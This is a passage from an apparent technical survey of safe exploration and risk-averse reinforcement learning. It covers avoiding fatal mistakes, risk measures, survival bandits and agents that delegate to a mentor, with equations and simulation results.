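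With these settings, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable part of another simulated piece of Mars, which contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. Without the check for a way back, the agent soon got stuck. Without the safety check, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move, as did an agent that moved at random. The researchers also had to tune the statistical model to make the rover both safe and useful, which is possible in a simulation but not for an agent that gets only one attempt.

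### Uncertain moves

SafeMDP assumes that each move has only one possible result, but a rover on sand or ice may slide into a state it did not choose. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such cases. The agent may head for a new state only if every state it might land in is safe. It must also have a way back that allows for slipping. From each state in the new safe set, some action must have a chance of bringing the agent closer to the old safe set and no chance of taking it outside the new one.

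The agent can then keep trying until it succeeds. If each attempt works with a probability of 0.35, twenty attempts are enough 99.98 per cent of the time. This reasoning failed in the valley with the uncertain slope, where one failure meant that all later attempts would fail. It is valid here because the agent knows the probability and the attempts are independent.

Shinde and colleagues tested their method on a simulated ground robot that moved as intended only 35 per cent of the time. With their method, the robot reached its goal in all 80 trials without entering an unsafe state. With an earlier method that did not allow for movement errors, it reached the goal in 35 per cent of the trials and entered an unsafe state in the rest.

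In a second version, the robot could be anywhere on a plane instead of on a grid, and the researchers dropped the requirement that it have a way back because this was too hard to compute. They also tried relaxing the safety margin step by step whenever the robot found nowhere new to go.

| Method, on a continuous plane | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% |
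| New method | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| New method, relaxing when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |

With a fixed margin, about 23 per cent of the robots stayed safe but didn't reach the goal. Relaxing the margin got most of those robots to the goal, but about three more robots in every hundred entered an unsafe state. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much is lost when a robot stands still.

### The safe region and the model

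The agents in the last two methods know where their moves may lead but not which places are safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study the reverse case in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Their agent knows which states are forbidden, but for each action it has only a set of possible next states that includes the true one. It may take an action if every possible next state is allowed and has at least one action that also meets this condition. The feasible zone is the set of state-action pairs that meet the condition.

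The zone and the model depend on each other. With a more precise model, each action has fewer possible next states, so more actions qualify as safe. A larger zone gives the agent more places to collect data, which makes the model more precise. Yang and colleagues alternate between the two until neither improves, a result they call an equilibrium. This equilibrium may leave out some safe actions. In a simulated pendulum task, the agent stopped with about 52 per cent of the zone that it could have used with perfect knowledge. The algorithm takes shortcuts because finding the most precise model exactly is another computationally hard problem, and these may account for part of the shortfall.

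They also prove that the zone can't grow without some assumption of continuity. Once the agent has the largest zone that its model allows, every way of enlarging it includes an action that could take the agent outside. The agent has to rule out that possibility before it can try the action. All its data come from inside the zone, so it can do this only if what happens inside is evidence about what happens outside.

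The method is less suited to a single life than its proofs imply. It lets the researchers start the agent in any state of the zone, as often as they like, so that it can try every action there. It also guarantees that the agent can stay safe forever, but not that it can return to states it has left. An agent without resets might therefore enter a safe part of the zone that it can't leave, and be unable to collect the rest of the data.

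### When to do nothing

An agent that explores outwards from a safe place largely chooses which situations it meets, but a self-driving car or a medical system often has to deal with whatever comes next. Liaw and Plaut model the second case as a series of situations $x_1, x_2, \dots$, drawn independently from the same distribution. In each one the agent either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to a policy that it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the loss can be any size. The origin represents a fully familiar situation, where committing is worthwhile, and the distance $\lVert x\rVert$ measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The average reward for committing, $r(x)$, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the agent learns nothing about it by abstaining.

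Committing blindly in the first situation can have infinite expected regret, and the proof is short. Suppose that the average distance $E\lVert x\rVert$ is infinite and that $r(x)=1-L\lVert x\rVert$. By abstaining, the agent would have received 0, so its regret for the first step alone is at least $L\lVert x_1\rVert-1$. Regret on later steps is never negative, so

$$E[\text{regret}]\ \ge\ L\,E\lVert x_1\rVert-1=\infty.$$

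An average can be infinite even when every distance is finite. With the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, the chance of exceeding a large distance roughly halves each time the distance doubles. The loss doubles at the same time, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the expected loss. The distance can double without limit, so the expected loss is infinite. The proof also works for an agent that commits with a fixed probability, such as 1 per cent, because a hundredth of an infinite loss is still infinite.

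Caution also fails if nothing is familiar. Suppose an agent lives for $T$ steps and every situation lies at distance $T$. In one world committing always gives 1, and in another it gives $1-LT$. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it commits. If it ever commits, it loses at least $LT-1$ in the bad world, and if it never commits, it misses a reward of $T$ in the good one. With $L=1$, $T=1000$ and both worlds equally likely, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about 500.

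Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works between these extremes. It draws a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits whenever a situation falls in a cube that it hasn't yet shown to be harmful. It tracks the average reward in each cube. Once that average plus a margin for chance and for differences within the cube is negative, the algorithm abstains there from then on.

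With $n$ dimensions and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the rewards, the expected regret is at most of order

$$T\left[\frac{(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)}{\sqrt[n+2]{T}}+\bar\nu(\ln T)\right],$$

where $\bar\nu(R)$ is the probability that a situation lies at distance $R$ or more. Inside the brackets, the first term is the price per step of learning in the region, and the second is the reward per step that the agent may miss outside it. For any fixed distribution, both shrink to zero as $T$ grows, so regret grows more slowly than $T$. But the first shrinks very slowly when there are many dimensions, and it says little about short lives. Even in one dimension, with $L+\sigma^2=1$ and no constant factors, it doesn't fall below 1, the most that an agent can lose per step by always abstaining, until $T$ reaches about 25 million.

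In simulations of up to 500,000 steps, the cautious algorithm did better than this bound guarantees. Liaw and Plaut compared it, in one dimension, with always committing, always abstaining and a standard optimistic algorithm. The optimistic algorithm did well when the reward for committing was always 1. When the reward fell with distance, it did well if very unfamiliar situations were rare, but its losses were enormous if the situations followed a Cauchy distribution. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations of reward and distribution. At 500,000 steps its trusted region has a radius of about 13, so with the Cauchy distribution about 5 per cent of situations fall outside the region and the algorithm automatically abstains.

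This protects an agent against ruinous losses, but not fully against death. Inside the region the algorithm still learns by making mistakes, and with $L=1$ a single mistake can lose up to about 13. If a loss of 5 were fatal, the designer would have to shrink the radius to 5 or less. Liaw and Plaut point out that a long enough life can make up for any error in their model, because every loss is finite, whereas no life is long enough to make up for falling into a trap.

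### Knowledge in another form

All these agents avoid fatal mistakes without a mentor, but none of them does so without prior knowledge.

| Method | What the agent must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Realistic probabilities for the terrain |
| Turchetta and colleagues | A safe start, the result of every move, how smooth the safety value is |
| Shinde and colleagues | A safe start, the probabilities of each move's results, how smooth the safety value is |
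| Yang and colleagues | The forbidden states, a safe start, a limit on how abruptly results change |
| Liaw and Plaut | A safe default, a familiar situation, $L$ and the noise level |

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still assumes known transitions, a known safe set and a known $L$. It explains that without the safe set, the agent could not show that any state is safe, so nothing would constrain its first action.

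The methods are useful because they need little of this knowledge. A designer can supply one number and one safe square instead of mapping every cliff. But the knowledge has to be right, and the agent may have no way to check it. Suppose the rover in the row of squares measures 5.5 at square 0 and 4.5 at square 1. It assumes that the value falls by at most 2 per metre, so it calculates that square 2 is at least 2.5 and drives there. If there is a sheer drop between squares 1 and 2, the true value could be −1, and the rover would have had no warning because both measurements fitted its assumption.

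An assumed limit $L$ on steepness is in effect a prior that gives no probability to steeper worlds. If the agent finds a steeper change and survives, it learns that $L$ must be larger than it thought. But it can't confirm from data that $L$ is large enough, because the steepest change may lie just outside the region it has explored.

Many methods for safe exploration based on Gaussian processes also need a bound on the safety function's norm, a measure of the function's overall size and roughness. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive this bound from what they usually know about a machine. In their numerical experiments, a wrong bound led to significant safety violations. They also found that most implementations lose the safety guarantee because they replace the proven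 margins of error with a rule of thumb, commonly a fixed factor of 2.

Their alternative bases safety only on $L$ and a limit on the measurement noise. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose what to try next, but no longer to determine what is safe. This is an improvement because an engineer can often estimate $L$ from physics or a good simulation, though the estimate still has to be right.

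Assuming a larger $L$ than necessary is a precaution, but it can stop exploration. Yang and colleagues tried several values of $L$ in a simple task where the agent controls the speed of an object on a line. The true value was 1.73.

| Assumed $L$ | Rounds of expansion | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

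An overestimate of 16 per cent stopped the agent almost where it began. The paper recommends starting with a high value and lowering it until the results are reasonable, without going below the true value. This is sensible in a simulator, but an agent with a single life can only find out that it has gone too low by making the mistake the limit was supposed to prevent.

The starting knowledge matters just as much. In the same task, the agent normally began with exact knowledge of a small region around its resting point. When Yang and colleagues reduced this knowledge to a single action in a single state, the agent found 0.04 per cent of the zone and stopped. This failure was harmless because the one action it knew was safe. An agent that is wrong about its starting point may be in danger before it has collected any data.

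A safe default can also be less safe than it looks. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is harmless in every situation. Standing still is usually harmless for a robot in a warehouse, but not for a car on a level crossing, and an aircraft can't do it at all. An agent like the car or the aircraft needs different defaults for different situations, and has to know in advance which one to use. It depends on the default most in unfamiliar situations, where it has the least experience of whether the default works.

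## Should the agent be averse to risk, and in what sense?

An agent that maximises expected reward takes some account of death, because a dead agent collects no more reward. It will still accept a one-in-five chance of dying if it expects enough in return, as it did with the untried action in an earlier section. This can look reckless for an agent with a single life, but anyone who wants the agent to be more cautious needs a reason beyond the reward it would lose by dying.

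### What expected reward already counts

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. The direct route takes ten steps through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes twenty steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

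The average per trip is misleading because it leaves out the later deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes. The expected total over the robot's life accounts for this loss. The direct route has the higher expected total if the robot has up to 22 trips ahead, and the safe route does if it has more. (If the robot has a fixed amount of time instead, the direct route allows twice as many trips, and the safe route becomes better at about 1,900 steps.) A robot that maximises its expected total will therefore take the safe route when it has a long life ahead, without any extra aversion to risk.

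### Averages over lives the agent does not have

The thesis *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* makes the more basic objection that expected reward is the wrong goal for an agent that gets no restarts. Such an agent's performance depends on a single total rather than an average of many, so the law of large numbers doesn't apply. If a company sends out a thousand agents, each with an 80 per cent chance of earning 1 and a 20 per cent chance of earning 0, their average will almost certainly be between 0.76 and 0.84, but a single agent will earn either 1 or 0. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) remarks that averaging over possible outcomes assumes "an infinite number of parallel universes".

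The standard reply is that the case for maximising an expected value holds even when a gamble is taken only once. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The proof does not require the gambles to be repeated. It also allows for caution, because utility need not be proportional to reward. In the earlier section's example, the agent chose between a sure 0.5 and an 80 per cent chance of 1. It should refuse the gamble if a life at 0.5 is more than 80 per cent as good as a life at 1, with death counted as 0.

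This reply seems correct, but the designer still has to find the right utility. If the robot might fall on a bystander, for example, the rewards it would lose understate the harm, so the designer should add a penalty.

Extra caution can also benefit an agent that cares only about its average reward, if it has underestimated a fatal risk, as some of the simulations below suggest.

### Four ways to measure risk

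*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes several criteria that can replace expected reward. The simplest is the worst-case criterion, which scores a policy by the lowest total reward it could produce, however unlikely that outcome is.

Exponential utility is more flexible. It scores a policy by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

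where $R$ is the total reward and $\beta$ sets the attitude to risk. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the score is close to the expected reward. The further $\beta$ falls below 0, the more weight the score gives to bad outcomes.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth, where the designer chooses the fraction. The probability of ruin measures only how likely disaster is, not the size of the reward. A designer can subtract a penalty for it or set a maximum, as Moldovan and Abbeel did when they required a minimum chance of getting home.

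Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 0.9 and a gamble that yields 1 with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise 0, which means death. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes includes the 5 per cent that yield 0 and another 5 per cent that yield 1, so it averages 0.5.

| Criterion | Gamble | Sure 0.9 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.95 | 0.9 | Gamble |
| Exponential utility, $\beta=-1$ | 0.92 | 0.9 | Gamble |
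| Exponential utility, $\beta=-2$ | 0.86 | 0.9 | Sure 0.9 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0.5 | 0.9 | Sure 0.9 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.9 | Sure 0.9 |
| Probability of ruin | 5% | 0% | Sure 0.9 |

The criteria are related. García and Fernández cite proofs that planning with exponential utility is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a set of possible models. In *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed another objective for planning under risk and showed how it relates to the earlier ones.

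Each criterion has a weakness when the bad outcome is death. The worst-case criterion gives a one-in-a-billion risk of death the same score as certain death, 0. If every available action carries even a tiny risk, the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. García and Fernández report a test in a simulated world with a cliff, where a worst-case learner's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

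CVaR has a milder form of the same problem. If it is computed over the worst tenth of outcomes, an action that pays 1 but kills with probability $p$ scores $1-10p$ until $p$ reaches 10 per cent, and 0 from there on. The agent is therefore very careful about small risks, and refuses any above 1 per cent if it can have a sure 0.9 instead. But it is indifferent between a 20 per cent and an 80 per cent risk of death, because both score 0.

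The probability of ruin distinguishes all these cases, but the agent has to know it. García and Fernández point out that the usual way of learning it, by trial and error, requires the agent to reach the disastrous states repeatedly, for instance by crashing a helicopter many times.

### A bet that grows on average and ruins most players

The ergodicity argument is a well-known objection to maximising expected value. It starts from a bet on a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average multiplier is $(1.5+0.6)/2 = 1.05$, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, a loss of about 5 per cent a round because $\sqrt{0.9}$ is about 0.95.

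After two rounds, a player who started with 100 has 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average is about 13,150 and the median is about 0.52. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead, and a few very large fortunes account for the high average.

"Ergodic" has a different meaning here than in earlier sections. A process is ergodic in this sense if one individual's average over a long time equals the average over many individuals at one moment. The two meanings are related, because traps can make these averages differ. If agents toss a coin in the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, each agent's long-run average is 0 or 1, while the average over all of them is 1/2. But a process can be ergodic in this sense and still be unsafe. On the delivery robot's direct route, the two averages agree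 because both eventually fall to 0.

Advocates of the argument recommend maximising the growth rate an individual experiences over a long time. In the example, the player should bet only a quarter of their wealth each round. Heads then multiplies their wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. The median player who starts with 100 has about 186 after a hundred rounds.

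Gamblers have known this advice since 1956 as Kelly's criterion. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets the programme as the same growth-rate maximisation, and criticises one of its most influential papers for never defining the problem it addresses. For this bet, the advice is also equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so an expected-utility theorist can accept it as one reasonable attitude to risk. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) generalises this link by writing an individual's long-run growth rate as the expected rate of change of a suitable transformation of wealth.

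That paper also defends the argument against the reply that one only needs to choose the right utility. If the payoffs are themselves measured in utility, expected utility grows by 5 per cent a round while nearly every player's utility shrinks. A defender of expected utility must then say that the bet is worth taking, since by definition the tiny chance of an immense utility makes up for the probable loss. Anyone who finds this absurd can conclude either that expected utility is the wrong goal or that no outcome could be that valuable.

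The argument is of limited use for fatal mistakes because it concerns the long run. *Menger 1934 revisited* concedes that time averages have practical meaning only if there is enough time for them to emerge, and an agent that faces one fatal choice has no long run to average over. Maximising the growth rate also gives death too much weight, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. An agent that did so would turn down any fortune that came with a one in a trillion chance of losing everything, and if all its options carried such a chance, it could not choose between them.

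Baumann and colleagues show that the bet causes trouble for learning systems too. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, learned betting policies that were less disastrous than staking everything but still lost money over time. They review three remedies. The first learns a transformation of the agent's accumulated reward, like the logarithm, and trains the agent on changes in the transformed total. The second adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the agent's objective. The third has the agent make the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it sees how the results multiply.

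The first two remedies produced winning policies in the coin game, and the third did better than ordinary training. But researchers have tried all three only in fairly simple environments. Learning the transformation also requires a record of how the accumulated reward changes over time, and an agent with one life might lose everything while producing it.

### When losses use up a budget

A player in the coin game may become very poor but never runs out of money. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a game in which the player can. The agent starts with a budget $B$ and chooses among several slot machine arms. Each pull adds a reward between −1 and 1 to the budget. If the budget falls to 0, the agent is ruined and must stop. The same model describes a medical trial that an ethics committee will halt if a treatment does too much harm.

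In the standard slot machine problem, an agent can explore early and use what it has learned later, but here a few early losses can end the game. Riou and colleagues recommend that the agent first play safely with arms that seem good, then explore once it has enough in reserve, and finally settle on the best arm.

The safest arm need not be the most rewarding one. If an arm's only possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and it wins more often than it loses, an agent that always plays it has a probability of ruin of

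$$\left(\frac{P(-1)}{P(1)}\right)^{B}.$$

In the main simulation, one arm wins 50 per cent of the time and loses 40 per cent, for an average reward of 0.1. A second arm wins 10 per cent of the time and loses 5 per cent, for an average of 0.05. With a budget of 9, always playing the first arm leads to ruin 13 per cent of the time, while always playing the second does so only 0.2 per cent of the time. A third arm loses more often than it wins, so always playing it makes ruin certain.

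The agent doesn't know which arm is which, and for every policy there is some set of arms on which another policy earns more, by an amount proportional to the length of the game. Riou and colleagues therefore look for a Pareto-optimal policy, one that no other policy can improve on for some sets of arms without doing worse for others.

They first prove a limit of this kind on the probability of ruin. The limit comes from dividing the budget among the arms and multiplying together the probabilities of ruin for agents that each play one arm alone with its share. If a policy has a lower probability of ruin than this product for some set of arms, it must have a higher one for another set. In the simulation, three shares of 3 give a product of $0.8^3\times0.5^3\times1$, or 6.4 per cent. An agent that knew which arm was safest could have reduced its probability of ruin to 0.2 per cent.

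The agent can reach the limit with a simple rule: divide its money into a separate account for each arm, and stop playing an arm once losses on it have used up its share. Riou and colleagues call policies that follow this rule EXPLOIT, and those with the same shares have the same probability of ruin. Their EXPLOIT-UCB chooses among the arms with money left in their accounts using UCB, a standard optimistic method that gives a bonus to arms the agent has seldom tried.

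A serious disadvantage of the rule is that the agent may abandon the best arm for good after an early run of bad luck. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE corrects this by starting again with larger shares whenever the agent's budget passes a new milestone, which gives abandoned arms another chance. A larger budget lets the agent explore more. Riou and colleagues prove that this policy is Pareto optimal if the milestones are further apart for longer games. The proof covers only rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

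In the main simulation, which lasted up to 20,000 rounds with a budget of 9, ordinary UCB led to ruin in 10 per cent of runs, Thompson sampling in 30 per cent, EXPLOIT-UCB in 5.5 per cent and EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE in 4.5 per cent. The table gives the percentages for other simulations.

| Budget | Average reward of each arm | UCB | Thompson sampling | EXPLOIT-UCB | EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
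| 9 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.1 | 15 | 31 | 9 | 8 |
| 30 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.1 | 57 | 75 | 40 | 52 |
| 30 | 0.01, 0.002, −0.1 | 68 | 76 | 50 | 56 |

With the same arms, raising the budget from 9 to 30 almost eliminated ruin, and Thompson sampling then earned the most. When even the good arms barely paid, a budget of 30 was not enough.

A low probability of ruin did not guarantee a high reward. In the main simulation, EXPLOIT-UCB was ruined far less often than Thompson sampling but earned about as little, because it often played an inferior arm until the end.

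Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, instead subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for ruin from the expected reward. Their algorithm estimates an arm's value by simulating a hundred futures, drawing at random from the rewards that arm has given. They tested it with eight arms, a starting budget of 0.5 and a limit of 500 rounds.

| Policy | Survived | Average final budget |
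|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| $\lambda=0$ | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| $\lambda=100$ | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| $\lambda=1000$ | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Even without a penalty, an agent that accounted for the rewards lost after ruin was much more likely to survive than one using ordinary UCB. A penalty of 100 improved both survival and the average budget. Raising it to 1,000 improved survival a little more but reduced reward.

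Veroutis and Godin explain that ruin both incurs the penalty and stops the agent from earning. But the version with no penalty already counts the lost earnings, and if its calculations were exact, adding a penalty could not increase its average reward. The penalty probably helped because it offset the bonus for trying uncertain arms, and because the algorithm works from few observations. This is evidence for making an agent more cautious than maximizing expected reward requires when its estimates are unreliable.

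Survival bandits are still more forgiving than most of the problems in earlier sections. In the version by Riou and colleagues, one pull can reduce the budget by at most 1, so an agent with a budget of 9 can notice its losses and change its strategy before the budget runs out. It would have no such warning if an arm could kill it on the first pull.

### Risk from chance and risk from ignorance

Suppose an agent can cross either of two rope bridges for a reward of 1. The first holds 95 per cent of the time, and nobody can predict when it will break. The second either always holds or never does, and the agent is 95 per cent sure that it holds. The risk comes from chance on the first bridge and from ignorance on the second. (Researchers often call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.)

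Some criteria treat the two bridges differently. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a version of CVaR that takes the expected reward in each possible environment and then averages over the worst environments, so the agent is averse only to ignorance. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR to the total reward itself, in a model where the agent's beliefs are part of the state, so the agent is averse to both ignorance and chance.

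| Criterion | Bridge that breaks by chance | Bridge of unknown quality |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CVaR over environments, worst tenth | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| CVaR over total reward, worst tenth | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the alternative is a sure 0.9, an agent averse only to ignorance crosses the first bridge and refuses the second, although each has a 5 per cent chance of killing it. This difference is hard to justify for a single crossing if the agent trusts both probabilities. In practice, though, there is good reason to treat ignorance more cautiously, because the agent may be able to reduce it by waiting or testing, and because a probability based on little evidence is more likely to be badly wrong.

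*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) tested aversion to both kinds of risk on a one-tenth-scale car that learned to drive fast over rough ground. Several neural networks each predicted a range of possible future rewards for an action. Each network's range represents chance, and disagreement between networks represents ignorance. The method pools the predictions and computes the CVaR, the average of the worst part of them. If only one network predicts that the car will roll over, the average of all the predictions remains high, but the CVaR drops sharply.

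The car also started with a low speed limit. The algorithm raised it only when the networks predicted with high confidence that slightly higher speeds were safe.

While learning, the real car crashed twice, both times at under two metres per second, and it ended up driving at 3.3 metres per second. With an earlier method, it crashed four times, twice at higher speeds, and ended up at 2.9 metres per second. These numbers are small, but the simulations gave similar results. The table shows the average number of times the simulated car rolled over in 250,000 steps.

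| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Final speed on flat ground (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning algorithm | 287 | 363 | 5.9 |
| RACER without its treatment of ignorance | 122 | 165 | 6.1 |
| RACER without the gradual speed limit | 108 | 152 | 6.9 |
| Full RACER | 69 | 100 | 6.8 |

Accounting for ignorance prevented about 40 per cent of the remaining crashes, and the full method was also faster than the standard one. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that networks trained on fewer crashes have more capacity left for ordinary driving. But too much caution slowed the car. The method worked well when it planned for about the worst tenth of outcomes, and its performance fell sharply when it considered only the worst twentieth or less.

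The method needs some actions that are safe from the start, such as driving slowly. It reduces crashes but does not eliminate them, and a car with a single life would not survive the first of the 69 crashes.

### Caution over a whole life

An agent's choice can also depend on when it assesses a risk. Suppose it has to take nineteen risks, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of death, to earn 0.9, and may then take a twentieth to earn 1 instead. If it dies, it earns nothing. The agent scores each option by its average reward in the worst tenth of outcomes. At the start, stopping after nineteen scores 0.08 and going on scores 0.05, so the agent plans to stop. Once it has survived nineteen, stopping scores 0.9 and going on scores 0.95, so it goes on. An agent that maximises expected reward would plan from the start to take the twentieth risk, and would keep to that plan.

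In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) consider how to assess risk for an agent that never stops learning while its environment or task changes. They require that the agent can assess risk with a finite memory and that new observations keep influencing its behaviour. They argue that neither of the usual approaches meets both requirements. A static measure assesses the total reward up to an end date, so it ignores everything after that date or, if there is no end date, needs unlimited memory. A nested measure works backwards step by step to keep the agent's plans consistent. Rojas and Lee say this prevents later observations from changing which option the agent considers riskier.

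The argument against nested measures seems too strong. Ordinary expected reward can also be calculated backwards step by step, and it gives consistent plans. Yet a Bayesian agent that maximises it changes its preferences whenever it learns something relevant.

Rojas and Lee propose measures of risk that the agent can estimate from a recent stretch of experience, such as the CVaR of its reward per step in the long run. They tested this in a world with a "blue" state, where the average reward was higher, and a "red" state, where the worst rewards were less bad. As they made the agent more averse to risk, it moved from blue to red. In another test, the rewards changed over time and the agent adapted.

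The theory for choosing the best policy assumes that the agent can reach every state in each task from every other state. It therefore excludes traps, and the tests involved no fatal mistakes.

### What a cautious agent never learns

An agent gets no evidence about an action it always refuses. Suppose the second bridge is in fact sound, and the agent assesses it by the worst tenth of outcomes. It scores the bridge at 0.5, keeps its guaranteed 0.9, and never finds out that it could have earned 1. Losing 0.1 per step may be reasonable to avoid a 5 per cent risk of death, but the same rule can make the agent give up far more. If the agent thought the bridge had a 10 per cent chance of failing, it would score the bridge at 0 and turn down a 90 per cent chance of earning 1 forever to keep a guaranteed 0.01.

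A Bayes-optimal agent can have the same problem, but it weighs what it might gain from the information. Extra aversion makes the agent more likely never to try the action. García and Fernández add that a learning algorithm that builds caution into its value estimates no longer estimates what the actions are really worth.

Aversion to risk makes harmless information more valuable. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or cross a bridge that it is 95 per cent sure will hold. Crossing earns 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it doesn't. A free and harmless test would show whether it will hold. For an agent that maximises expected reward, the test raises the value of its best plan only from 0.95 to 0.98, because it would have crossed anyway. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the worst tenth of outcomes, the test raises the value from 0.6 to 0.8. The cautious agent therefore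 has much more reason to inspect the bridge, watch others cross, or ask a mentor who knows it.

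## What does asking for help make possible?

With a mentor, Heaven or Hell becomes an easy problem. The agent asks before its first action, and the mentor goes right in one environment and left in the other, so the agent reaches Heaven without guessing. The impossibility proof no longer applies, because it depended on the agent seeing the same thing in both environments before it chose, and now the agent sees the mentor make a different move in each.

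The agent can also learn from the answer. In the version where it must keep taking the correct action to stay in a good state, one request can be enough for its whole life. The mentor would never take action $a$ in the environment where $a$ is fatal, so when the mentor takes $a$, the agent learns that $a$ is safe without having to try either action first. It can then take $a$ without help from then on.

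This inference is only as reliable as the assumption that the mentor never takes a fatal action. Several agents have been designed to learn this way, differing mainly in what they assume about the mentor and how they decide when to ask.

### A mentor who avoids traps and is sometimes right

In delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy developed, the agent either acts or delegates to the mentor, who acts in its place while the agent watches.

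An early version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required the mentor to know both the environment and the reward. Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, asked how this could be safe if the mentor was a "soft-maximiser", which prefers better actions but gives every action some probability. Such a mentor would sometimes fall into the trap itself. The 2017 post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* instead requires that the mentor never take a catastrophic action, but it need only have some positive probability of taking a nearly optimal one.

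Kosoy's 2019 paper states this as two conditions. If $\upsilon(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the mentor takes action $a$ in state $s$, then in every state

$$\upsilon(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\; a\in\mathcal A^0(s),\qquad \upsilon(a^*\mid s)>\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } a^*\in\mathcal A^*(s).$$

$\mathcal A^0(s)$ contains the actions that lose no long-run value, which excludes stepping into an avoidable trap. $\mathcal A^*(s)$ contains the actions that are best for a sufficiently patient agent. A mentor who chooses among ten slot machines at random meets both conditions for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, since none of the machines is fatal. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would be safe but would never do better than random, so it has to learn to act alone.

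The algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent starts with a list of $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each one pairs an environment with a description of how the mentor would behave in it.
2. At the start of every interval of $T$ steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and looks up the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses. If the mentor might take this action under every hypothesis still on the list, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
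4. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
5. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If that includes the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

The untried action from an earlier section (80 per cent likely to give a reward of 1 forever and otherwise fatal, against a sure 0.5) illustrates this. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The mentor takes the new action more than one time in ten if it is safe, because it is then the best action, and never takes it if it is fatal. An agent that wants to try the new action therefore delegates. If the mentor takes it once, the agent can rule out the fatal world. If the mentor keeps declining, the probability of the safe world falls below 5 per cent after at most 42 requests. With $\eta$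 at 5 per cent, the agent then stops considering the safe world and stops asking.

The same reasoning limits the number of requests in general. The agent asks about an action only when under some hypotheses the mentor sometimes takes it and under others the mentor never does. Each answer therefore carries information of at least order $\eta\varepsilon$. The agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so the expected number of requests is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

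The threshold stops the agent from continuing to ask over ever smaller doubts, but it may also make the agent drop the true hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the chance of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 0.9 per cent with ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001. Even an agent with a perfect mentor therefore runs a small risk of a fatal mistake.

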